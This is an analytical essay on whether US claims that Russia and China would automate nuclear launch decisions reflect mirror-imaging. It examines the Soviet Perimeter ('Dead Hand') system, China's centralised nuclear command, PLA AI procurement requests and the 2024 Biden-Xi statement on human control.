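# The mirror-imaging critique of US claims about Russian and Chinese nuclear automation

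## What US officials and analysts claim, and what the critics object to

American officials and analysts have often said, or implied, that Russia and China are readier than the United States to let machines decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Critics who make the mirror-imaging argument say this claim rests too much on American assumptions about what a nuclear planner fears and would build, or on worst-case readings of thin evidence, and too little on what Moscow and Beijing have done. Defenders of the claim answer that the Soviet Union did build a partly automatic system for retaliation, and that the critics are themselves mirror-imaging when they expect foreign governments to share American scruples.

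The dispute concerns nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, links, procedures and people through which a state warns, orders and restrains its nuclear forces. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) by Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. So a statement like "the Russians have automated nuclear command" can be true of one component and false of nearly all the others.

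### Four things "automation" can mean

- Machines that warn. Software sorts the signals from satellites and radars and flags a possible launch. Existing early-warning systems already do this with semi-automated technology, as Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes.
- Machines that advise. A program condenses intelligence or compares options for people who then decide. The head of US Strategic Command told senators in March 2025 that it would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making", with the AI subordinate to human authority.
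- Machines that pass authority or orders along. A system relays a launch order that a human has given, or hands the power to give one to somebody lower down when the top falls silent.
- Machines that launch. The machine itself gives the order to fire, with no human decision at that moment.

When automation is limited to warning, advice or transmission, a person can still refuse to act. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system gave a false warning of five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, did not believe it. The system automated warning, the first sense on the list, and it failed badly, but it could not launch anything.

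Two assessments show little sign of a gap between the United States, China and Russia in the use of AI for advice. In September 2025, Shanahan said he saw no evidence that any nuclear state, including the United States, intended to put AI directly into its NC3. A year later, the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* described the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to bring AI tools into nuclear command to process more information faster. The two statements are hard to reconcile, though they were made a year apart and Shanahan's "directly" allows for tools that feed the system from outside.

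A problem arises when writers use evidence of one kind of automation to support claims about another. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an essay for War on the Rocks, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) worry that "a country like Russia could automate the use of nuclear weapons", and cite as a precedent Perimeter, the Soviet (now Russian) backup command system often called Dead Hand. By their own description, Perimeter would watch for a nuclear attack and then delegate launch authority to a lower-level official. It would therefore automate the transfer of launch authority but leave the launch itself to a person. They carefully call it "semi-autonomous", but they use it to support a worry about machines that launch weapons themselves.

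Christopher Ford, a former US official, makes the same move, though he starts out more sceptical. His *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, published by New Paradigms Forum, calls fully autonomous nuclear systems "not terribly likely", then cites Perimeter as an example of a major power being willing to accept "automatic nuclear weapons use". ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* is a conversation with the former officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, and its summary says it will explain why Russia needs "an automated nuclear chain of command" and the United States does not. That phrase could describe a system that only relays orders without human messengers or one that automates much more, and it doesn't specify which.

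### The claims

The claims differ a lot in how much they assert about nuclear launch. Work (2015) asserts the least, since his claim is not about nuclear weapons. In *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work at the CNAS Inaugural National Security Forum*, he offered what he called a hypothesis that authoritarian regimes regard people as the weak link, and so "they will naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions". He immediately went on to treat this as something he knew ("Why do I know that?"), citing the Soviet reconnaissance-strike complex, a scheme for joining sensors to precision weapons, which he said was going to be completely automated.

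That scheme was conventional, and Work told the audience that his whole talk was about conventional deterrence. His evidence in 2015 was a remark by the chief of Russia's General Staff about a future "fully roboticized unit" and China's heavy investment in robotics. Defense One (2015) reported the contrast in general terms, as an American way of using AI that relies more on humans than the Russian or Chinese way. A reader could easily extend this contrast to nuclear command, but Work did not. He also recalled that the United States had planned in 1956 to give battalion commanders release authority over the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon the size of a football. Such predelegation (leaders giving subordinates advance authority to use nuclear weapons) is not automation, but it weakens his contrast because it shows a democracy prepared to loosen central control when a weapon seemed to require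 it.

On May 2, 2024, Paul Dean, a senior arms control official at the State Department, told reporters that the United States, Britain and France had committed themselves to human control of nuclear weapons, and that the United States "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation" (The Japan Times, 2024). His request made no claim about Chinese or Russian practice. Fox News carried the firmest version of the American position: "We would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI."

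The missing promise is weak evidence for the implication that Moscow and Beijing want to keep the option of automation, though they may. If a lack of written rules showed such a wish, it would show one in Washington too. The pledge Dean had in mind appears to be a 2022 working paper in which the three Western powers undertook to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Shanahan points out that the paper does not mention AI, and that the State Department drafted similar language for its declaration on military AI but the published text does not mention nuclear weapons. *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh 2025) cites Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists, who said that, as far as the Federation could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether or how AI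 should be used in NC3.

Lowther and McGiffin (2019) go further in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, and critics most often have them in mind. They focus on what they call attack-time compression. Soviet bombers of the 1950s would have taken hours to reach the United States. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes, a submarine-launched one about 15, and a hypersonic cruise missile might leave six. They reason that a president who cannot detect an attack, decide and direct a response in that time may have to decide beforehand. An AI system would then detect the attack, pick a response from the approved options and direct it.

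Lowther and McGiffin list three alternatives to AI: forces that can ride out a first strike, a policy of pre-emption on strategic warning, and weapons close enough to rivals to put them under the same time pressure. They think all four options, including AI, carry serious risks. Near the end, they write that neither Russia nor China is held back by the "moral dilemmas that keep Americans awake at night", but they give no evidence for this. In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2019), Lowther complained that critics had made a straw man of the article, since AI was only one option of four, but he repeated the comparison, describing the rivals as "unencumbered by Western values". He and McGiffin returned to the subject in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published by War on the Rocks in March 2024.

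Oddly, the launch automation that two Americans, Lowther and McGiffin, propose for the United States would do more than Perimeter, the Russian system they describe. They say that Moscow meant to activate Perimeter only in the exceptional case where Soviet leaders feared losing control of their forces. Their own proposal would be "far more than an automated 'dead man' switch", because the machine would choose the response based on its own assessment of the attack. They justify it partly by arguing that less scrupulous rivals would not hold back.

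The commentator Gordon G. Chang makes the boldest claim. His late 2025 piece for the Pacific Research Institute, *In the Age of AI, Will Machines Start a Nuke War?*, states as fact that Russia, with Perimeter, "already has put nuclear weapons under autonomous control". He infers China's intentions from its refusal to discuss a ban at talks in Geneva in May 2024, which he says "suggests it too will employ AI for this purpose".

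In the Russian half of his argument, Chang treats a system that others describe as delegating authority to officers as one that launches on its own. In the Chinese half, he reads too much into Beijing's silence. *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024) reports that in the same months Beijing also gave no substantive answer on missile launch notifications, a crisis hotline or avoiding clashes of interest in space. Because Beijing declined nearly everything, its response on any one item reveals little. Chang also leaves out the joint statement on human control that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in November 2024, a year before he wrote. His remaining evidence on Chinese intentions is largely e-mails from like-minded analysts. One told him that China was "marrying nuclear-tipped missiles to powerful artificial intelligence capabilities", which could mean guidance,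 targeting or almost any other use.

### Mirror-imaging and worst-case assessment

The term mirror-imaging comes from intelligence work. Heuer (1999) defines it in *Keeping an Open Mind*, a chapter of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, which collects articles first written for CIA analysts. An analyst who mirror-images lacks knowledge of the other side and so predicts that it will behave as the United States "would act under similar circumstances". Heuer accepts that analysts may have to do this when they have nothing better, but says they should never put much confidence in the result. *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce 2016) reprints a chapter in which Davis, a CIA veteran, calls the same error a rationality bias, because analysts supply what they, "as American-trained rationalists", think would make sense to the foreign leader.

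Worst-case assessment, by contrast, means treating the most dangerous reading of uncertain evidence as the working assumption. Planners often have good reason to do this, and Work said that a defence programme looks at what adversaries could do, "not necessarily intentions". It becomes an error when someone later mistakes the planning assumption for a finding about what the adversary wants.

Mirror-imaging and worst-case analysis can lead to opposite conclusions. In 1977 American analysts had evidence of what looked like a South African nuclear test site, but many dismissed it because South Africa had no enemy on whom it could usefully drop a bomb. They were mirror-imaging, and a worst-case reading would have been more accurate. Heuer's other nuclear example is the failure to foresee India's tests of 1998. In both cases Americans underestimated what a foreign government would do, whereas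 the critics of the automation claims say that Americans overestimate it. The critics can therefore use Heuer's definition of mirror-imaging, but he offers no precedent for the kind of error they allege.

The critics don't generally use the term mirror-imaging. In *Whither Skynet?* (2019), the fullest reply to Lowther and McGiffin, O'Brien criticizes their article for "an unrealistic assessment of nuclear threats" and for thinking that "risks another Team B debacle". Team B was a panel of outside experts the CIA convened in 1976 to reassess Soviet power. It produced a much darker picture, a good part of which proved wrong. O'Brien is objecting to worst-case assessment and does not mention mirror-imaging. Peter W. Singer argues from the rulers' interests. In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, he writes that authoritarian leaders are "even less inclined to hand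 over consequential decisions" than elected ones. No single text seems to combine these arguments under the name mirror-imaging. The critique is a reconstruction from several writers, so it has to rest on its logic more than on anyone's authority.

### What is being projected

Mirror-imaging is the mistake of assuming that other countries are like one's own, but analysts who claim that Russia and China are more willing to automate are describing a difference from the United States. A critic who calls this mirror-imaging has to identify an American trait that the analysts have wrongly attributed to Russia and China.

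One motive that US analysts may be projecting onto Russia and China is the fear of decapitation, an attack meant to destroy the leadership or its links to its forces before it can order retaliation. Chang argues that China would gain from automation because killing its leaders would no longer make sense if an automatic strike followed. He cites no Chinese source for that motive, so he may well have supplied it himself. The criticism fails for Russia, because Soviet leaders had this fear themselves and built Perimeter in response. Lowther and McGiffin noticed the difference in outlook, remarking that the danger looked very unlikely "from a Western point of view".

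The American preoccupation with speed is a better candidate for mirror-imaging. Lowther and McGiffin think Russia's new weapons shrink the US president's decision time, while O'Brien thinks they reflect Russian worry about American missile defences, which is what Vladimir Putin had said they were for. By O'Brien's account, Avangard, a hypersonic glide vehicle, is slower over a long flight than an ordinary intercontinental missile and so gives more warning. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo threatens ports and coastal cities, not a command post in Nebraska. If O'Brien is right, Lowther and McGiffin mistook their own side's anxiety for Russia's purpose. That mistake is about missiles, and it extends to automation only with the further premise that rivals feel the same need to respond within minutes. A state that plans on launch on warning (firing after sensors report an attack but before the warheads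 land) does feel that need, but one that expects to absorb the attack and retaliate later has much less use for a machine that decides in seconds.

The mirror-imaging label fits the last candidate, the rational planner, best. Lowther and McGiffin describe a Russian or Chinese planner who faces the same problem as an American one, has the same options, and differs only in lacking moral scruples. They do assert a difference, but their planner is still modelled on an American with one trait removed. That difference supports the prediction that rivals will automate only on the assumption that conscience is what has held Americans back, and their own account of US history suggests otherwise. They write that US leaders were reluctant to give launch decisions to machines because of "the dramatic consequences that a system failure would have". A ruler in Moscow or Beijing with no moral qualms would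 still have that reason, since an accidental launch would bring retaliation against him. Lowther's reply to the critics further weakens the moral contrast, because he says there that "fear and self-interest trump morality", with few exceptions. If that also holds for Americans, the missing scruples explain very little, and the prediction needs evidence about what the Russians and Chinese have actually built.

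## How Perimeter works and what it shows about Russia

Most of the Russian evidence concerns Perimeter, which the Soviet Union developed in the 1970s and early 1980s. According to the best available accounts, much of the system is automated, but a few officers in a bunker decide whether to fire. But those accounts come from a small circle of people, and some senior Soviet officials described the system differently.

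### The sequence, step by step

Perimeter is a backup to the ordinary launch procedure, which is described in *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book on Russian nuclear forces edited by the analyst Pavel Podvig. Satellites and radars report an attack, and the supreme commander (now the Russian president) decides on a response with the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. In the Soviet system, no launch order could go out until the early-warning network had produced a "missile attack" signal. For a first strike, the central command post would have had to generate that signal by hand, on the orders of both the supreme commander and the defence minister, so the supreme commander could not start a nuclear war alone. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) describes a similar check today. Three men carry the "nuclear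 briefcase", and permission to launch needs codes from at least two of them.

Perimeter covers the case where nobody is left to run that procedure. The sequence below draws on the chapter and on accounts by Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on the system, and David Hoffman, the journalist who wrote the system's best-known history, *The Dead Hand* (2009).

1. The leadership switches the system on during a crisis. This is a human decision, and it amounts to advance permission to retaliate.
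2. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on home territory, using seismic shocks and other effects such as light, radiation and air pressure. This is automatic.
3. Equipment checks whether the links to the supreme commander and the General Staff still work. This is automatic too. By Yarynich's account, if the links were intact and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passed with no further sign of attack, the machine would assume that the people in charge were alive and shut itself down.
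4. If there have been explosions and the links are dead, the machine passes launch authority to the duty officers in a bunker, over the heads of the normal chain of command.
5. The duty officers decide whether to launch the command rockets. This is the last human decision.
6. The command rockets fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, broadcasting the launch order and the codes. Missiles in silos can then fire automatically, without the crews at their regimental command posts. Submarines and bombers can probably pick up the signal as well.

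For the silo missiles, at least, the duty officers are the last people who could refuse to launch. It is less clear how free they would be to refuse. Hoffman wrote in West Hawaii Today (2012) that they "might someday make a doomsday decision about whether to launch", which sounds like real discretion. But he had told Daily Kos, in *If you would understand anything, observe its beginning and its development* (2009), that the three or four men had a checklist of whether the switch was on, whether the lines to the Kremlin were cut, and whether there was evidence of nuclear strikes. If all three were true, they could launch. If instruments have already filled in the checklist, an officer can still decline, but he is a weaker safeguard than someone who has to form his own view of the attack.

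### Where the evidence comes from

Perimeter became public on October 8, 1993, when the New York Times published *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, an op-ed by Bruce Blair (1993), a Brookings Institution scholar who had interviewed Russian missile officers at length. Blair described a Soviet missile test of November 1984, in which American intelligence had tracked two missiles fired 40 minutes apart and seen nothing unusual. He said the Soviets had been exercising a system that let thousands of warheads be "launched automatically if the top nuclear commanders were killed". Some American intelligence analysts thought such a system unlikely but possible, according to a New York Times report that the Roanoke Times (1993) carried the next day.

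Blair's wording changed over time. By 2007 he was describing the system to Slate as one for "semi-automatic" retaliation, but Blair (2014) wrote of a "dead hand" apparatus that "automated retaliation". Writers can therefore quote Blair in support of almost any view of Perimeter, and the 1993 op-ed alone is a poor guide to his later views.

"Semi-automatic" is ambiguous. It could describe a system that launches by itself once a leader switches it on, or one that, once switched on, signals an officer to launch. Only the first automates the launch. Much of the argument about Perimeter is over which one the Soviets built.

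The account with officers in the bunker came from Yarynich. Hoffman wrote in West Hawaii Today that Yarynich got the job of perfecting a troubled, "partially automatic" system in 1984, and Perimeter went on duty the following year. In the early 1990s Yarynich cautiously passed key details to Blair, whose organisation published Yarynich's book on nuclear command in 2003. Hoffman knew him too. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* states in a note that there is "almost no information" about Russian command and control, and the sources it lists are chiefly Blair, Yarynich and an article by the military historian Steven Zaloga. The three or four accounts that agree therefore rely a good deal on Colonel Yarynich, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. He was well placed to know, and he was no apologist. He came to criticise hair-trigger alert and thought it "utter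 stupidity" to have kept Perimeter secret.

The other main body of testimony is more independent but much messier. From 1989 to about 1994, researchers for BDM, a Pentagon contractor, interviewed former Soviet officers and weapons designers. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, presents the results. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published it for the National Security Archive in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. Four witnesses discussed an automatic trigger for the command rockets, and they split evenly.

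General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, said in December 1992 that Russia had a system in place "right now" that would launch every remaining missile even if all the leaders and command centres were gone, with "no need for anyone to push a button". When the interviewer, John Hines, asked whether an earthquake might set it off, Korobushin replied that the system was not on and that Russia would activate it only in a crisis. Vitalii Kataev, a senior official in the Communist Party's defence industry department, also said that the automatic version existed. He said the leader would remove a block, and sensors attached to each command rocket would then trigger the launch.

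Viktor Surikov, who had been deputy director of the main Soviet missile research institute, told Hines and colleagues that he and his staff had designed this trigger, with seismic, light and radiation sensors. His director and the party secretary for military industry approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, chief of the General Staff from 1984, turned it down, and the trigger "was never realized". General Andrian Danilevich, who advised Akhromeev on doctrine, agreed that the Soviets had explored the idea and dropped it as too dangerous.

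Surikov, the system's designer, said that Korobushin was the adviser who persuaded Akhromeev to reject the automatic trigger, yet Korobushin insisted to the Americans that the automatic system existed. Surikov may not have known of a later decision to adopt it. Or Korobushin may have been boasting, since he had just been asked about Presidential Directive 59, a 1980 American policy that the Soviets read as a threat to kill their leadership, and had answered that it "would have been futile". Korobushin and Kataev were not independent witnesses. Hines and colleagues record that Korobushin's interview took place in Kataev's office, that Kataev joined in, and that the written version came from notes.

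Surikov and Danilevich seem more believable on this point. Surikov had good reason to be proud of his design and no obvious reason to say that it failed. Danilevich's explanation for the rejection, that an automatic trigger could start a war by accident, fits other accounts. Still, all these men were speaking from memory, and Burr and Savranskaya leave open whether the automatic mechanism ever became fully operational.

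*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes a second automatic design, an early plan for Perimeter. The leadership could switch the system on at the first warning, and the command rockets would launch by themselves unless somebody sent a stop order within a set time. The Soviets rejected this plan because they might not be able to stop the process once it had begun. The chapter concludes that "by all indications" they never deployed Perimeter in that form, and that command rockets need a human order. However, it suggests that a guaranteed-launch feature may have been meant for a very deep command centre then under construction in the Urals.

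### How far this supports the critics

Soviet estimates supported the fear of decapitation. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had chaired a missile forces committee on science and technology, calculated that the Soviet Union would be able to launch only two percent of its missiles after a full-scale attack. The missile forces' own institute estimated ten percent. A single military cable connected Moscow with the Far East. Burr and Savranskaya report that nearly all the BDM interviewees thought the United States was preparing to strike first. Kataev recalled that his department treated the early 1980s as a "pre-wartime period" and kept someone on duty every night.

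That makes the rejection of the automatic trigger the critics' best Russian evidence. Around 1984 the Soviet military had a motive, a finished design and the approval of the industrial side, but according to the more believable testimony, it still rejected the trigger. It worried about an accidental war, much as American leaders, according to Lowther and McGiffin, worry about system failure. The rejection is hard to explain if only conscience holds governments back from automation.

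The American response to the same problem fits the critics' argument less well. American studies had also found that a few Soviet weapons could destroy the US leadership and its means of sending orders. Presidents responded by giving generals and admirals advance authority to use nuclear weapons. Blair writes that the Soviets would not do this because it was "anathema" in a political culture of centralised control, so they built deep bunkers and the dead hand. In *The Plight of the Russian Military and Nuclear Control*, a paper for a US commission on missile threats, Blair called tight central control a core value of that culture and judged that the safety features of the Soviet command system often exceeded American standards.

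Blair's explanation supports the critics' picture of leaders who hate to delegate the launch decision. But in his account the Soviets turned to a machine because they distrusted their subordinates, which is close to what Robert Work suggested about authoritarian regimes. If Yarynich is right about the duty officers, Perimeter differs less from predelegation than Blair suggests. It gives subordinates launch authority in advance, under stated conditions, and uses a machine to check that the conditions hold. An American commander with predelegated authority presumably had to judge that for himself. Soviet leaders were willing to let subordinates launch and to let a machine determine when they could.

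Yarynich also saw Perimeter as a way to make a hasty launch less likely, a purpose American readers rarely expect. A Soviet leader warned of an attack might have only minutes to choose between launching on what could be a false alarm and risking the loss of his forces. With Perimeter, he could instead switch the system on and wait. Nothing would happen if the alarm was false, and retaliation would follow a real attack even if he was dead. On this view, the system could discourage a hasty launch even while it was secret, because the person it had to reassure was the leader himself.

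The logic is sound, but there is little sign that Soviet planning relied on it. Korobushin told Hines and colleagues that his forces were preparing only for launch on warning, which the Soviets called a retaliatory-meeting strike. Missiles were ready to launch within 60 seconds, and an order from Moscow took 13 seconds to reach every launch site in the country. Perimeter gave a leader the option of waiting, but it is unknown whether any leader would have taken it when his generals had been drilled to launch on warning.

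### The American rockets

The United States had command rockets first. Its Emergency Rocket Communications System, in service from the 1960s until 1991, put a radio transmitter on a missile so that launch orders could still reach the forces if other links failed. Danilevich thought of the Soviet rockets as the same type of system, built later. When Hines pointed out that somebody had to push a button to launch the American rocket, Danilevich agreed.

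Both systems used rockets to transmit a human order. But the American system had no sensors to confirm that an attack had happened and no mechanism for transferring authority to someone new. It only transmitted orders from people who already held authority. Those orders went to crews, who had to authenticate them and then act on them, whereas the Soviet signal could launch silo missiles without a crew. The American rockets therefore show that broadcasting orders this way does not indicate a preference for automation, but they are not a precedent for Perimeter as a whole.

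Some of the Soviet witnesses suspected the Americans of automating the launch decision, just as American analysts suspected the Soviets. Korobushin said he had feared an attack partly because of American flying command posts that used "the recorded voice of the president" to activate launch commands. Danilevich said he knew that the Americans had also had ideas for an automatic trigger.

### What the defenders can still say

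Even on the account most favourable to the critics, Perimeter transfers launch authority based on sensor readings, and the United States is not known to have fielded a system that does this. Defenders are right to call this a real difference, but it concerns how authority is passed on and doesn't show that Russia lets a machine launch nuclear weapons.

Early warning supports US claims about Russian automation better than the arguments usually made for them. According to Ryabikhin, a Russian arms control specialist and former air force officer, designers of the Soviet satellite warning system first planned a visual channel alongside the automatic one, so that an operator could help evaluate what the satellites detected. They later eliminated the operator channel, arguing that top professionals had written and tested the algorithm, while an operator had less training and depended on his "emotional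 state". Changes in the threat level are now automatic, and an operator can only submit reasons for blocking a report. Work attributed this view of people as the weak link to authoritarian regimes, and here Russian engineers acted on it. They automated the warning, but the president and his advisers still decide how to respond.

Ryabikhin also describes a new generation of the missile forces' command system, due from 2016, that can send combat orders straight to the launchers. This delivers human orders faster and leaves fewer people along the way who might stop them.

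The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of those forces, said in 2018 that it had even been improved, but warned that it might become ineffective once the United States left the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. "Improved" could mean many things. The changes on record by 2001 were to the rockets and did not affect who or what decides to launch. The Soviets and then the Russians moved the transmitters from one type of missile to another, most recently to a version of the mobile SS-25.

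The decision logic could have changed without anyone outside knowing. Ryabikhin calls the system's characteristics unknown and mentions unconfirmed information that its central component uses artificial intelligence software. That rumour deserves little weight by itself, partly because people apply the term AI to Perimeter so freely. Engadget ran an extract from a book by Buchanan and Imbrie under the headline *The Soviets once tasked an AI with our mutually assured destruction*, although the system of 1985, as Yarynich described it, needed nothing more sophisticated than sensors and a few if-then rules. But the defenders don't need the rumour, because the evidence for a human at the last step is about the 1980s and 1990s. Using it to describe Russia in 2026 assumes that nothing important has changed.

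Poseidon, the nuclear-powered underwater drone that Vladimir Putin unveiled in 2018, doesn't help settle this. It would steer itself across an ocean to a coastal target, but people would still decide whether to launch it. The same is true of a ballistic missile, which also flies without human control after launch. Poseidon's long journey raises the separate question of whether its operators could recall it.

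Defenders of the US claims can still point out that Russia has made no public pledge of human control comparable to the Western one or to the statement by Biden and Xi. One possible reason is that Perimeter, or its successor, would violate such a pledge. But the Western pledge covers actions critical to "informing" a decision as well as executing it, and Russia's highly automated warning system might conflict with that even if officers still launch the rockets. Moscow may also find the uncertainty useful. When Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, alluded to the Dead Hand in a public quarrel with Donald Trump in the summer of 2025, the threat was more effective because it came without an assurance that a few duty officers would have to agree.

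## China's no-first-use policy and central control

No system like Perimeter is publicly known to exist in China, so claims that Beijing would let a machine launch nuclear weapons rest on inference, as do most of the replies. The replies begin with the kind of nuclear force China built. China tested its first nuclear device in 1964 and adopted a no-first-use policy, pledging never to be the first to use nuclear weapons.

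In *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China*, Cunningham (2019) reconstructed China's command system from textbooks for Chinese officers, military histories and army newspapers. By her account, Chinese leaders wanted a force that could absorb a nuclear attack and then strike back, and that only they could put on alert or use. Negative control prevents unauthorized use of the weapons, while positive control ensures that they work when leaders give the order. Cunningham finds that Chinese leaders have chosen negative control where the two have conflicted.

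### The chain of command

The Central Military Commission (CMC), China's highest military body, has commanded the missile force directly since 1967, whereas the other services take orders through regional commands. Xi Jinping, who also heads the Communist Party, chairs the CMC. A launch order would probably go from the CMC to its joint operations centre, then to Rocket Force headquarters in Beijing, and down through a missile base, a brigade and a battalion to a launch company. Headquarters can also skip levels and send the order straight to the unit.

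Accounts differ on who must authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Cunningham writes that both the CMC and the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top political body, must authorise any alert or use. Peter W. Singer, in his essay for AI Frontiers, says that under China's "Chairman Responsibility System" the CMC chairman alone has that authority. The difference matters in a crisis because one man can decide much faster than two committees, but in both accounts only China's top leaders can make the decision.

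According to Cunningham, the Rocket Force also keeps its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, in a central depot tunnelled into a mountain in Shaanxi province. The warheads leave the depot only when the leadership raises the alert level, and special support units then fit them to the missiles. Until then, a launch company has no warheads, so no computer fault or rogue officer could fire a nuclear weapon. China probably has electronic locks on its warheads by now, which in Cunningham's view would make separate storage redundant. The leaders have kept the warheads separate anyway, although this makes the force easier to destroy in a first strike.

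Cunningham also found no evidence of predelegation, even for an attack that kills the leadership. According to a 2004 Chinese textbook, liaison officers carry orders to missile units in person if an attack cuts the units' communications. The Soviets used command rockets to get orders to units that were cut off.

Xi's recent behaviour suggests that the preference for tight control persists. According to the US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), his anticorruption campaign has removed two Rocket Force commanders, and in 2023 he brought in officers from the navy and air force to run the service. A leader with so little trust in his missile officers is unlikely to give them launch authority in advance, though the same distrust can also make automation attractive.

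Central control is harder to maintain over submarines because a courier can't reach a submerged boat. Cunningham notes that this may lead Chinese leaders to consider predelegating launch authority at sea. When she wrote, it was unclear whether the submarines would carry nuclear missiles in peacetime.

In Chinese sources, "automated command system" means roughly what Americans mean by computerised command and control, but a reader without this background could easily take it for launch automation. The missile force started work on its system in the 1970s and had it in all its units by about 1998. The system transmits orders, combines intelligence and lets distant commanders watch launch preparations by video. An early version, tested in 1985, was a microcomputer that could handle Chinese characters and pass on a commander's spoken instructions. A reference book for the missile force gives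 "military command automation system" as another name for any system of command, control, communications and intelligence.

### Does delayed retaliation remove the motive?

Critics infer from this design that China doesn't need the speed of automation if it plans to retaliate later. They also infer that the Communist Party has no apparent wish to delegate the nuclear decision, because it has kept that decision with its top leaders for sixty years even though this made its weapons somewhat less likely to survive an attack.

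The point about speed is sound, but speed is only one reason to automate. The Soviet Union built Perimeter because it feared decapitation. The system was purely a means of retaliation, so China could build a similar one without breaking its no-first-use pledge. China would also have sensors to build on. By the late 1980s it had a ground network for detecting nuclear explosions, and the Chinese military's official glossary lists seismic waves and radiation among the ways to detect one, both of which the Soviet system used. With no known predelegation and a much smaller arsenal than the Soviet Union had, Chinese leaders arguably had more reason than Soviet leaders to worry about what would happen if they died in a first strike.

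The critics therefore need evidence of how Beijing dealt with that worry, and Cunningham supplies some. China set up reserve and rear command posts, which it staffs at the higher alert levels. It also added cables, satellites and radio links, with couriers as a fallback. As far as outsiders know, the leaders accepted the remaining risk. This is better evidence than the pledge, because separating warheads from missiles involves a substantial sacrifice and making a pledge does not. However, Cunningham's sources are mostly textbooks and histories from before 2016, and she cautioned that better warning systems would force the leaders to reconsider the balance.

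### The 9,000 requests

Critics also point to what the Chinese military is trying to buy. Singer writes in AI Frontiers that projects using AI for nuclear decisions "did not feature once" in a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

The study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), is by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul and was published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They collected requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, used keywords and a language model to pick out those related to AI, and had the model translate them. They then read a large subset themselves, checking the Chinese originals. They report no finding about nuclear decisions in either direction. Singer may have inferred his claim from the lack of a finding, or heard it from someone who had searched the data.

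Even if the claim is right, the sample is a poor place to look for a nuclear launch system. It contains no classified documents, and Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems in it. The PLA was advertising largely to companies that had not worked with it before, often with small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and it would not commission the country's most secret software that way. The missile force has its own research institute, which solved the early problems of the "automated command system" in-house. Probasco and colleagues also largely set aside requests about satellites for later work, so their analysis could miss some early-warning projects.

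The absence is still some evidence against Chinese launch automation, because the PLA was surprisingly open about other sensitive work. It published requests for tools to track satellites precisely enough to target them, to jam satellite communications and to produce deepfakes for use in Tibet. But Probasco and colleagues noticed that the requests on space targeting were shorter and less detailed than the rest, which suggests that the PLA says less about more sensitive subjects. Nuclear command would be among the most sensitive. Singer's claim should therefore lower the estimated odds of Chinese launch automation only slightly.

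Many of the requests are for AI that gives advice. The PLA asked for systems that would forecast social unrest and political tension from news and social media, and for at least one that would help commanders plan responses to "major international and domestic events". Probasco and colleagues think such tools appeal especially to the PLA because it doubts the judgment of its own officers. They warn that relying on them too heavily could increase the risk of miscalculation and escalation. These tools could matter in a nuclear crisis even if their specifications never mention nuclear weapons, because a leader who reads a forecast that the United States is about to attack may act on it, regardless of who ordered the software or why.

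### What Chinese specialists fear

Some of the Chinese strategists Cunningham cites question whether launching on warning is prudent, since a false alarm would leave very little margin for error. That argument does not depend on AI, but it applies with more force when software decides what counts as an attack. Chinese analysts also worry about cyberattacks on the command system, and Probasco and colleagues note that Chinese scholars often remark on how hard it is to secure networks even in peacetime. An attacker who got into an automated warning or launch system could feed it false signs of an attack. Singer adds that recent PLA wargames have practised ways to mislead an opponent's AI, which gives the officers involved good reason to suspect that an opponent could mislead theirs.

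Like the Soviet worries about an accidental war, these Chinese warnings make it hard to argue that only Americans see the danger. But they may not tell us much about Chinese policy. Semafor's *China’s nuclear thinking has shifted* summarises an essay by Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, who says that many top Chinese officials and experts are uninformed about the government's nuclear strategy. If so, a Chinese scholar who writes that automation would be reckless may know no more than a well-read foreigner about what the Rocket Force is building.

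Zhao also thinks China's approach to nuclear weapons is not "as philosophically unique as once thought". If he is right, the mirror-imaging critique is weaker, because it depends on Chinese planners thinking differently from American ones. The more alike they think, the less Americans will go wrong by reasoning from their own side's habits.

### The Biden-Xi statement

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Paul Dean of the State Department had asked for a similar statement six months earlier. The affirmation is the best direct evidence of China's declared position, though it is narrower than people often assume.

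The statement Xi agreed to covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not software that reports an attack, ranks the options or relays an order. The Western powers' 2022 commitment was broader because it also covered informing the decision. China could therefore fully automate its early warning and still comply with the statement.

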